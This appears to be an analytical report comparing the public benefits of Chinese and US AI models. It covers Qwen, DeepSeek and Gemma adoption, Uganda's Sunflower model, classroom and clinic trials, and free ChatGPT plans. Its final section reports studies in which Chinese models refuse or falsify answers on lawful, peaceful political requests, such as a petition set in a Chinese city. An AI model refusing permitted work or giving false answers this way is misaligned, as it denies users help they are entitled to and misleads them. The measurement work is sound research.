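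Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market is doubtful. Microsoft derives its estimates from anonymised data on the use of its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The Chinese research firm QuestMobile measures the country's apps more closely. *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026) reports that in September 2026 users of ByteDance's Doubao opened it 72 times on average and users of DeepSeek 66 times. These averages per user don't give market shares, but it is hard to believe that Doubao and all the other Chinese apps shared only 11% of the market less than a year earlier. People who had Alibaba's Qwen app opened it fewer than 20 times that month, although Qwen is the world's most downloaded model family.

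US products lead in far more countries than Chinese ones do, but their lead in users must be considerably smaller because China has a very large share of the world's users. QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps there in May 2026, 85% more than a year before, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026).

Microsoft's newest figures are estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product from April to June 2026, across 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). They don't separate users of US apps from users of Chinese apps.

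| Economy | Share who used generative AI, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The figures for the Emirates and Thailand come from InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, and those for South Korea, the United States and Japan come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The IT之家 article lists the previous quarter's figure, 70.1%, for the Emirates.

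There are roughly 5.3 billion people of that age in the world, so 18.8% is about a billion users. Microsoft (2026) adjusts its raw data for each country's internet access, population and mix of devices. The estimates depend mostly on these adjustments where people go online mainly by phone and few use Microsoft's products, as in much of Africa, so the estimates for poor countries are probably the weakest.

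With that caution, AI use averaged 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap widened again in the spring, after downloads of Chinese open models had grown about twelvefold in a year. Free model weights have spread among developers much faster than AI tools have among the public in poorer countries.

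## What downloadable models have made possible

Download counts show that people took a model, but not whether it did them any good, which depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a clinic's staff take ten minutes to write a letter unaided, three minutes with Google's Gemma and two with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen saves eight minutes a letter, and a report on its benefits would probably quote that figure. But without Qwen the clinic would have used Gemma, so Qwen's existence is worth only one minute a letter:

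benefit of a model = result with the model − result with the best alternative

The best alternative might be an American open-weight model, a closed model behind an API, an older program or nothing at all. A hospital that can't send records abroad has to rule out foreign hosted services, and a university in China can't officially buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. The result should also matter to the user, such as time saved or the size of a harvest. Most published accounts of open models don't report results like these.

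### Scientists

Researchers leave an unusually good record of which models they use, because they name them in their papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for language models that scientists had used as a research tool or studied. Names alone are poor evidence. Some are ambiguous, such as "Solar", which is a language model but nearly always means sunlight, and many papers mention a model only in passing. Dunivin therefore trained small classifiers to judge from the surrounding text whether a name meant the language model and whether the researchers had used it. Another classifier removed statements that authors had used ChatGPT to help write the paper.

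This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that detects use agreed with its training labels 89% of the time, and another language model supplied most of those labels. Some papers are surely misclassified, but errors of that size can't explain the large shifts below.

About 60% of the papers use several model families (all versions of GPT count as one family). In the 2026 papers of this kind, open-weight families made up 59.3% of all uses. This is weak evidence that researchers need open-weight models, because those comparing models want a wide range and include well-known models whether or not they would choose them for other work. Qwen appears in 62.1% of these papers and GPT in 64.6%.

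In the remaining 40% of papers, researchers chose a single model family. GPT's share of these papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while open-weight families reached 44.0%. Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight papers, or roughly 27% of all one-family papers, and most of those used Qwen.

Dunivin also estimated how the choice varies with where a paper's first or last author works, adjusting for date and research field. The closed share in this table is the remainder after subtracting the two open shares.

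| Authors, 2026 | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one at an institution in China | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Scientists with no link to China chose other countries' open models twice as often as Chinese ones. The Chinese lead in science therefore comes largely from scientists in China, who also have the worst alternatives to Chinese models. These figures are approximate, because Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen, compared with 77% of all papers that relied on a single model family.

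Some of Qwen's growth also came from replacing Llama, another free model. Llama's share of one-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. A scientist who switched from Llama to Qwen gained only the difference in quality between the two models.

A model's use in a paper doesn't prove that the scientist needed it, and Dunivin says the data can't separate the effects of price, performance, language and habit. For example, Dunivin used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label 3,000 passages of text for the study, a job that many cheap models could have done for a few dollars at most.

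Some research needs downloadable weights. A scientist may want to examine or change a model's internal numbers, or rerun an experiment after the provider has retired the model. The US models Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss allow this too, so the benefit comes from open weights in general. Chinese labs add to it when their model is better suited to the work.

### Sunflower, a language model for Uganda

The best-documented case in a poorer country is Sunflower, which translates and answers questions in most of Uganda's 40 or so languages. It was made by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that has been a government partner since 2023. At the launch in October 2025, Sunbird's chief executive said that big technology firms would not cover these languages because they were not "economically viable", according to the China Media Project.

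To build the model described in *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) first had to find text, much of which existed only on paper or on the radio. They scanned out-of-print books and dictionaries, collected Bible translations in 28 languages, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from the station Simba FM. After cleaning, they had about 750 million characters. Even if every character were a token, that would be about 1/48,000 of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen 3.

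They then continued the ordinary next-token training of two Qwen 3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, on the Ugandan text. Training the larger model took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. At $5 per chip-hour, a high estimate, that run would cost $320, not counting failed attempts, salaries and translators. Next, they trained on examples of instructions and good replies. The resulting model translated well but tended to get stuck in endless loops and make up facts, so the team trained it again on pairs of better and worse answers.

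To test Sunflower, professional translators translated 100 sentences into each of 31 languages, on subjects including farming advice, banking and obstetrics. The main score, chrF, measures how many short runs of characters a machine's translation shares with the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sunflower scored highest in 24 of the 31 languages. The table averages the scores for translation into and out of English, and includes results from a school-style knowledge test in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

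| Model | Translation (chrF) | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, 32 billion weights | 0.40 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.35 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.29 | 65% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights, unadapted | 0.22 | 38% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights, unadapted | 0.19 | 28% |

Training on Ugandan text doubled Qwen's translation score. Before that training, Qwen scored barely above chance on the four-option knowledge test, and Google's much smaller Gemma model did better. Qwen scored slightly higher than Gemma on a second translation measure. These results don't suggest that Qwen had a head start in Ugandan languages, so Sunbird could probably have built something similar on Gemma.

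Sunbird could not have done so without any open model. InkubaLM, which its developers trained from scratch on five African languages, has only 0.4 billion weights and scored 25% on the Swahili part of the knowledge test, compared with 49% for Sunflower. A free base model therefore helped Sunbird a great deal, though a Chinese one may have helped only a little more than an American one would have.

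Sunflower also depended directly on American open models. The team transcribed the radio shows with an adapted version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser. They used a translation model from Meta to turn English sentences into extra training material for languages with little text. The Hewlett Foundation in the United States and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work.

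Qwen's licence may have been one of its advantages, because Google's terms for Gemma 3 would have required Sunbird to pass on Google's restrictions to everyone who built on Sunflower. Google dropped that requirement with Gemma 4.

Sunflower compares less well with closed models for a Ugandan who has a good internet connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not far behind it on translation, and GPT-4o was far ahead on knowledge, even in Luganda (53% against 37%). Both closed models are now old. Sunflower still has the advantages that anyone can adapt it and a smaller version can run offline. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF* is a compressed edition for computers without a graphics chip, though it is somewhat less accurate.

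### Why its makers turned to Gemma

For newer work, Sunbird used Gemma, Google's family of smaller models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains why. Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They fit on a phone, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read.

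Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* is small enough to run on a phone and accepts text, images and recordings of up to 30 seconds, in 69 African languages. Sunbird's earlier speech version of Sunflower used the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which needs a server. The new model is still a preview, and Sunbird warns developers not to build working services on it yet.

Sunbird AI still uses Chinese models. It publishes *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which handles text in 67 African languages, alongside the Gemma version. According to its notes for the Qwen version, quality varies by language, roughly in line with how much training text exists.

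Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better. Sunbird's record supports this. Its most valuable asset is its collection of text and recordings, which it can use to train any open model, so it can change base models with little difficulty.

In 2026, Sunbird had a good American alternative, but Chinese competition may be part of the reason it is so good and so freely licensed. OpenAI has admitted that such competition was part of its motive for releasing gpt-oss. If Google had the same motive, Qwen has benefited even people who use Gemma. The benefit test's simple subtraction leaves out this indirect benefit, and nobody can tell how large it is.

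Other developers built on Gemma. Crane AI Labs used it to make a Swahili model with a billion weights, then released one for Luganda. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* lists Ugandan banks and government ministries among the partners Crane's work has attracted. Google has an obvious interest in publicizing this work, and a partnership may be no more than a trial.

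### What farmers have gained

国际在线's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), Chinese state radio's summary of a New York Times article reported from Kenya and Uganda in August 2026, describes a Ugandan coffee grower who uses Sunflower to exchange information about his crops and how he runs his farm. In northern Uganda, Sunbird and a non-profit called Amara Hub have built a service that lets farmers ask for and share farm information by speaking their own language. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* says the service is needed because agricultural advisers are scarce, internet connections are poor, and many farmers can't use a text-based tool.

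These accounts make it believable that some farmers find the tools useful, but they don't show larger harvests or higher incomes. The government's claims are mostly about the future. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of Uganda's Ministry of ICT says that farmers "will receive weather updates and crop advice in their local dialects".

Researchers can measure how advice affects Ugandan farmers. *Training Ugandan coffee farmers on agronomy practices more than pays for itself* reports a study by the International Food Policy Research Institute that compared the gains from training farmers with the cost. Agronomists think Uganda's 1.8 million small coffee farmers could more than double their yields with the best methods, so good advice could be worth a lot. No comparable study of Sunflower seems to exist.

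A good trial would randomly assign villages to three groups. One would get the usual advice, another a voice service running on Sunflower, and the third the same service running on the best closed model. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the service helps, and comparing the last two would show whether it matters that the model is downloadable. Without the third group, a successful trial could not show whether Qwen in particular made a difference.

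Such a trial would also need to count mistakes. Volunteers whom Sunbird asked to look for faults in Sunflower found that it would answer questions about things that don't exist, sometimes replied in the wrong language, and often mistranslated single words. A farmer who asks for the name of a pesticide could easily get a mistranslation.

### Small firms and public bodies

The New York Times report, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, refers to "thousands of developers across Africa" who took up Chinese models in the past year. Kenyan entrepreneurs use them for legal and business services, Nigerians have built teaching tools for secondary schools, and Ghanaians are making local chatbots. This first-hand reporting shows that the uses are varied, but not how many of the products have lasted or how many customers they have.

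China Daily reports that a Kenyan company used a model from the Chinese firm DeepWisdom to develop Yotu Health, an app that helps people monitor their blood sugar and keep to their medication. Another of its articles describes a dozen young programmers near Nairobi whose app identifies crop disease from one photograph. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to advertise Chinese technology, and its stories are decent evidence that the apps exist but very little evidence that they have improved anyone's health or reduced crop losses.

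In the state radio summary, several African developers compare using a Chinese open model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. The comparison works well for control, since the provider of a closed model can cut off access. It works less well for cost, because small users usually pay less to rent a model from a host than to run their own server. The summary also reports that Chinese companies give African developers free computing time and engineering help, so part of what developers value is the support that comes with the weights.

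ИноСМИ's *Пекин победил в гонке ИИ. Вот чем китайские модели превосходят американские* (2026), a Russian translation of a Foreign Policy article by Lizzi C. Lee, compares open models to the Chinese batteries and motors that African firms build into their own electric motorbikes. The foreign supplier sells a part, and the local firm designs the product and keeps the customer. The article also reports that people download 39.6 million copies of Qwen a month in a compressed format meant for ordinary computers, against 7.5 million of Llama. These figures reflect use by small users more closely than total downloads do.

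In Asia, public bodies and universities have done much of the adapting. Akera and colleagues describe Sailor, a family of models for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao, which a Singapore company's research lab and the Singapore University of Technology and Design built on Qwen. AI Singapore has built versions of its SEA-LION model on both Gemma and Qwen. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has also built on a US model. Its research arm used Llama 2, then the best free base available, to build SeaLLM for eight Southeast Asian languages.

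There is little evidence from small businesses in richer countries. Known European users such as Siemens and Renault are large companies with alternatives, and no firm in the South Korean survey reported using Chinese AI services. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is better documented than most, but Hugging Face is a specialist AI company, so its experience is a poor guide to what a dental practice or a town council could do.

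How much a small organisation gains from choosing a Chinese model depends on the size of model it needs. Gemma is a close substitute among models that fit on a phone or laptop, and gpt-oss-120b is an option for organisations with one good server chip. Chinese models are hardest to replace at the largest sizes, where US labs publish few open models. But a small firm would nearly always have to rent a model that large from a host, so it could also consider a cheap closed model.

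### What free weights leave out

**Computing power and electricity.** Adapting a model takes little computing power or electricity. The eight-hour run for the larger Sunflower used about 45 kilowatt-hours in the chips, at their maximum draw of 700 watts each. Running a public service takes much more, because the machine has to stay on. One such chip at full power uses about 510 kilowatt-hours a month, before counting cooling and the rest of the computer, and a power cut stops the service. An organisation can avoid the local grid by renting machines abroad, but its users then need a working internet connection, which many farmers in northern Uganda lack. These limits are a practical reason to use small models that run on a phone.

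**Text and speech in local languages.** Labs cannot release language data that doesn't exist, so Sunbird's team made its own by scanning, transcribing and hiring translators. A better base model would not have spared them that work. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a programme that funds projects for health, farming and the courts, in languages with more than 500 million speakers in total.

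American companies also contribute, including Google, which keeps its best models closed. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes WAXAL, an open collection of African speech data that Google launched after working with African universities. Developers can use it to train Chinese models as easily as American ones. A speech collection may well help speakers of a neglected language more than another downloadable model would, since several good ones are already free.

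**Trained people.** Sunbird had engineers who could adapt a model and native speakers who could tell when it was wrong. Few schools or clinics have either, so a downloadable model is useful to them only if someone else turns it into a product. A growing number of organisations in Africa can do this. In October 2026, the South African startup Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), the company trained it from scratch, without a foreign base model, for 12 African languages, English and French.

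## What hosted services give the public

The developer of a hosted service does the technical work, so staff at a clinic without engineers can use ChatGPT on a phone even though they can't adapt a downloaded model.

| Route | What the user needs | Who keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
| Free assistant app, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek | A phone, an internet connection and a country where the service operates | The developer |
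| Small open model on a laptop | About 4 GB of spare memory for 8 billion parameters, and the skill to install it | The user |
| Kimi K3 on rented machines | About $35,000 a month, and engineers | The user's organisation |

Hosted services can also run on open models. A Ugandan farmer who speaks to Sunbird's voice service, for example, uses one that a local non-profit built on open weights. The public benefit of closed models is therefore what the apps of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer beyond what a local organisation or a Chinese company could provide with an open model.

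### Free versions and cheap plans

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats and a button that makes the model reason for longer, according to its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In October it moved free users to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, while paying subscribers got the stronger GPT-6 Sol, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

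Unlimited chat on a model this small probably costs OpenAI little. At Luna's API prices, a person who asks 20 questions a day, each as long as the farm service's, would cost about 24 cents a month.

The free version of ChatGPT has much tighter limits on everything other than text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for uploading files, analysing data and creating images, and Medina (*ChatGPT gratis*, 2026) warns Mexican readers that they will reach these quickly. Medina also lists the monthly prices that subscribers in Mexico pay for a better model.

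| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price in Mexico | Model in the main chat |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 pesos | GPT-6 Luna |
| Go | 110 pesos | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus | 399 pesos | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro | From 1,700 pesos | GPT-6 Sol |

ChatGPT Go costs just over a quarter as much as Plus. It offers more data analysis and a longer memory than the free plan but uses the same model. Free and Go users see advertisements in some countries, including India since August. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see people's chats and that no ads will appear beside topics such as health or politics (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

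Anthropic doesn't offer its best public models on its free plan. The usage limits of the $20 Pro plan don't cover Fable either, so Pro subscribers who want it pay for credits on top of the subscription.

People who pay nothing therefore get little of the US lead in capability, and may even be slightly behind. 凤凰网科技's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites an intelligence ranking that placed Luna below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's app is free and probably runs V4.1 Flash, since the company retired V4 Pro. If so, its users have the better model by that ranking. The headline includes the joke that OpenAI has turned into Doubao, ByteDance's free assistant, because giving the newest model to everyone was already normal in China.

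Free Chinese assistants matter most in places that OpenAI doesn't serve, such as mainland China and Belarus. Where people can use both Chinese assistants and OpenAI's, a non-paying user's choice depends less on the assistants' ability than on language, extra tools and who receives the conversation.

### Programmes for chosen groups

US labs also give fuller access to groups they select. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences to Indian institutions, including two that are very hard to get into, the management school IIM Ahmedabad and the medical institute AIIMS New Delhi. Millions of Indian students use ChatGPT, so the licences cover a small and rather privileged share of them.

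OpenAI and Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, plan to teach AI skills to 30,000 drivers, couriers and merchants over two years. They started in Singapore, by far the richest country on their list, and won't reach Vietnam until 2027. These programmes publish how many people they enrol. Finding out whether the course raises drivers' earnings is harder, and would require comparing them with similar drivers who didn't take it.

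### What trials found in classrooms

Education has the best evidence because researchers have randomly assigned pupils to use AI or not. They usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

*Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026), reports the largest trial in a poor country. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly replies with questions rather than answers. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or computer for about 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. All the teachers had the same training,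 whether or not their classes used Gemini, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests.

The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large. The team equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of learning. That conversion implies that a pupil in a low- or middle-income country typically gains only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year, so the large figure reflects pupils' slow usual progress as much as the effect of the tutoring.

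Stronger pupils benefited more. The gain grew by about 0.2 SD for each SD by which a pupil started above average, so a pupil one SD below average gained only an estimated 0.06 SD, while a pupil one SD above gained about 0.45 SD. A ministry that adopted the programme to help struggling children might widen the gap between them and other pupils, a risk the Google team acknowledges.

The schools used Google's Pro models of late 2025. Nobody ran the same lessons on an open model, so the trial can't show whether the lessons needed a closed one. Open models have since reached that general level of ability, and a teacher or developer could instruct one to ask questions instead of giving answers. Whichever model it chose, a school would have to pay for a device for every two pupils, an internet connection and a trained teacher.

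*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested ordinary chatbots with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half the rooms could use AI, mainly ChatGPT running GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without AI. Those from the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead.

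About 30% of the students in the AI rooms didn't use AI, so the average gain for those who did was probably larger. Students who asked for explanations kept their advantage, while those who had the chatbot write the essay lost it. This difference is uncertain because only 9% of AI users, which must be about seven people, had it write the essay. They also chose to use AI that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

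Many free models now surpass GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The Middlebury gains are therefore good evidence for the value of free assistants, whether American or Chinese, and give little reason to pay for a frontier model.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils whose tutoring involved LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, gives reason to distrust small trials like this one. Two studies in the review, with 51 and 60 participants, report gains of about 1.5 SD. For a much larger study of 943 Turkish high-school pupils, the reviewers pooled the results for a plain chatbot and one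 with teacher-designed hints and found an effect of 0.03 SD.

*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for US graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found AI and human tutoring equivalent, but its equivalence test rules out only differences larger than a quarter of a standard deviation in students' gains. It also randomly assigned students to tutors running on different models, which is the right design for testing whether a better model teaches better.

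### Work and medicine

Studies have found gains in professional writing, programming, customer support and other jobs while workers have AI to help them. Contractor and Reyes point out that results are mixed when researchers take the tool away. In one study, senior patent lawyers did better afterwards and junior ones didn't. In another, programmers who had used AI to learn a new software library scored substantially worse on a test without it. Employers care mainly about the work done with AI, so for most jobs the gains made with AI may matter more, provided the service stays available.

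The best medical evidence comes from Kenya, where researchers tested AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes, in a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 Penda Health clinics. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold. After a warning from the program, she listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed.

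The overall results are less striking than Njeri's case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that an earlier study at Penda's clinics found fewer documented errors, but a later trial of AI Consult 2.0, apparently the one NPR describes, found no significant change in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. Both findings can be right, because many patients at a primary clinic recover even if the clinician makes a small mistake, and finding a heart defect early would not necessarily change a patient's health within 14 days.

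OpenAI now offers a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians, but only to verified medical professionals in the United States. Kenyan clinical officers can't get it, though doctors in poorer countries have fewer specialists to ask and arguably need it more.

### Proofs that anyone can read

A scientific result can benefit people who never use the model that produced it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Claude had helped to find of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

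In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that people outside the labs posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI also established that the minimum work needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 2.25. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school.

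The evidence that frontier models were needed is much stronger for these results than for the tutoring gains. Anthropic reported that a Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human help. The model had not been released, so outsiders could not have bought the same ability at the time. Kimi K3, the strongest open model of the summer, was well behind US models in hard mathematics.

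Outsiders can read, check and extend the proofs for free, but for now mathematicians and computer scientists gain most. The public may wait a long time for practical benefits. A method that is faster for sufficiently large problems can be slower at the sizes engineers deal with, and a proof about prime numbers does not improve the products people use.

OpenAI also gives some scientists free access to its tools. The programme began in July 2026 with a plan to cover 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. OpenAI has since doubled the planned number to 200,000 worldwide, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. A grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, and by default OpenAI doesn't train on what they send. OpenAI awards the next 50,000 grants to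 the first eligible researchers who apply, which favours those who hear about the programme early.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Patients in China encounter AI through public services as well as apps. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a review of hospitals' announcements and research papers, found that nearly 90 leading hospitals in more than 20 provinces and regions deployed DeepSeek within months of its release. The hospitals mainly intended it to help doctors diagnose and treat patients.

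Many of the top hospitals run DeepSeek on their own machines. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists the PLA General Hospital and Peking Union Medical College Hospital among them. The PLA General Hospital, a military hospital, uses Huawei's chips because its data must not leave the building. Peking Union runs the full R1, which at 8 bits per weight is too big for a standard server of eight 80-gigabyte chips. Smaller hospitals will mostly need a smaller model or a shared service, and according to the study, the big hospitals' methods may not suit them.

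Open weights were useful here because Chinese hospitals can't buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. Without DeepSeek, the hospitals would probably have used Qwen or another Chinese model, so DeepSeek alone may have done little more than let them start earlier. Chinese models as a group made a much larger difference.

How much patients gained is unknown. The public record clearly shows a prior assessment for only 21 of the 58 hospital-deployed models in the review. It includes results for 13 and identifies risks and ways of dealing with them for five. A hospital may test a model without announcing it, so these counts probably understate the testing. Even so, Penda's clinics ran a randomised trial and published a disappointing result, and other clinics can learn far more from that than from a long list of deployments. Chinese schools and local governments also use these models, and trials with a comparison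 group seem to be rarer there.

### Who supplies the advances

If another argument for closed models is right, US labs deserve some credit even for the benefits of Chinese open models. Frontier research is expensive, and Brookings argues that control over a closed model gives its developer a strong incentive to keep investing in it. On this view, US labs pay to find out what is possible, and open models then make it widely available at low cost. The timing is consistent with this, since Chinese models have reached each new level of capability months after US ones.

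But being first doesn't prove that the others were following. The chip controls also pushed Chinese labs to find more efficient designs of their own, and Shao and Graylin argue that publishing the weights let the labs draw on researchers around the world.

Reasoning models show that the influence runs both ways. OpenAI launched o1, the first widely known one, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Other labs learned that the approach worked, but not how to do it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining its method, which used GRPO, a technique the company had published in 2024. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training strengthens the ones that beat the group's average. GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the second model that earlier methods used to predict the expected score. The Allen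 Institute for AI in Seattle then used GRPO to train an Olmo model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much these labs learned from DeepSeek's papers. Chinese borrowing from US labs is easier to see, for example when a Chinese model starts from Llama's weights or when a US lab accuses a Chinese one of distillation. The public record therefore probably overstates China's share of the borrowing.

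US spending still seems to speed up open models, since even a secretive lab shows its rivals which goals are worth pursuing. If so, cutting that spending would also delay the free models that clinics and schools use. The length of the delay would depend on what Chinese labs would have discovered on their own.

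## Censorship, security and misuse

Critics of Chinese models often group together censored answers, data sent to China and help for hackers, but these problems have different causes. A problem is due to the country if it would remain after a Chinese company closed its model, and due to openness if it would remain after an American company published similar weights. Closed US services also do harm, sometimes to people who never use them.

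### How Chinese rules shape answers

China's government issued rules for public generative AI services in the summer of 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Officials also audit how models answer sensitive questions, but each company works out its own way to make its model comply.

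Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Many were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that censors had removed from Chinese websites. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

False answers are harder to notice than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

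The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese labs simply had worse training data, their models should do badly on those questions too. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one tested in a version from before the rules took effect. This is what one would expect if the rules matter, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say that their study can't establish cause.

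Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that each group of four models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
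|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The US models were also more cautious about China, for reasons the experiment can't identify. Their gap was 23 points and the Chinese models' was 62, which leaves about 39 points specific to the Chinese models.

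Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people, including more than half of those in support of the government. They refused 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Research on Chinese social media had found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The models follow the same pattern, though they also refuse a good deal of plain criticism.

Liu and colleagues found firm evidence that Chinese models are more cautious about China's own politics, but much weaker evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests. The Chinese models' extra reluctance was 18 points larger for the political requests. But about 24% of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large.

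### Whether the language matters

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, about sensitive subjects in four languages and measured the share of official Chinese talking points that the model went along with. The share was 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. On an earlier, smaller set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 went along with 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

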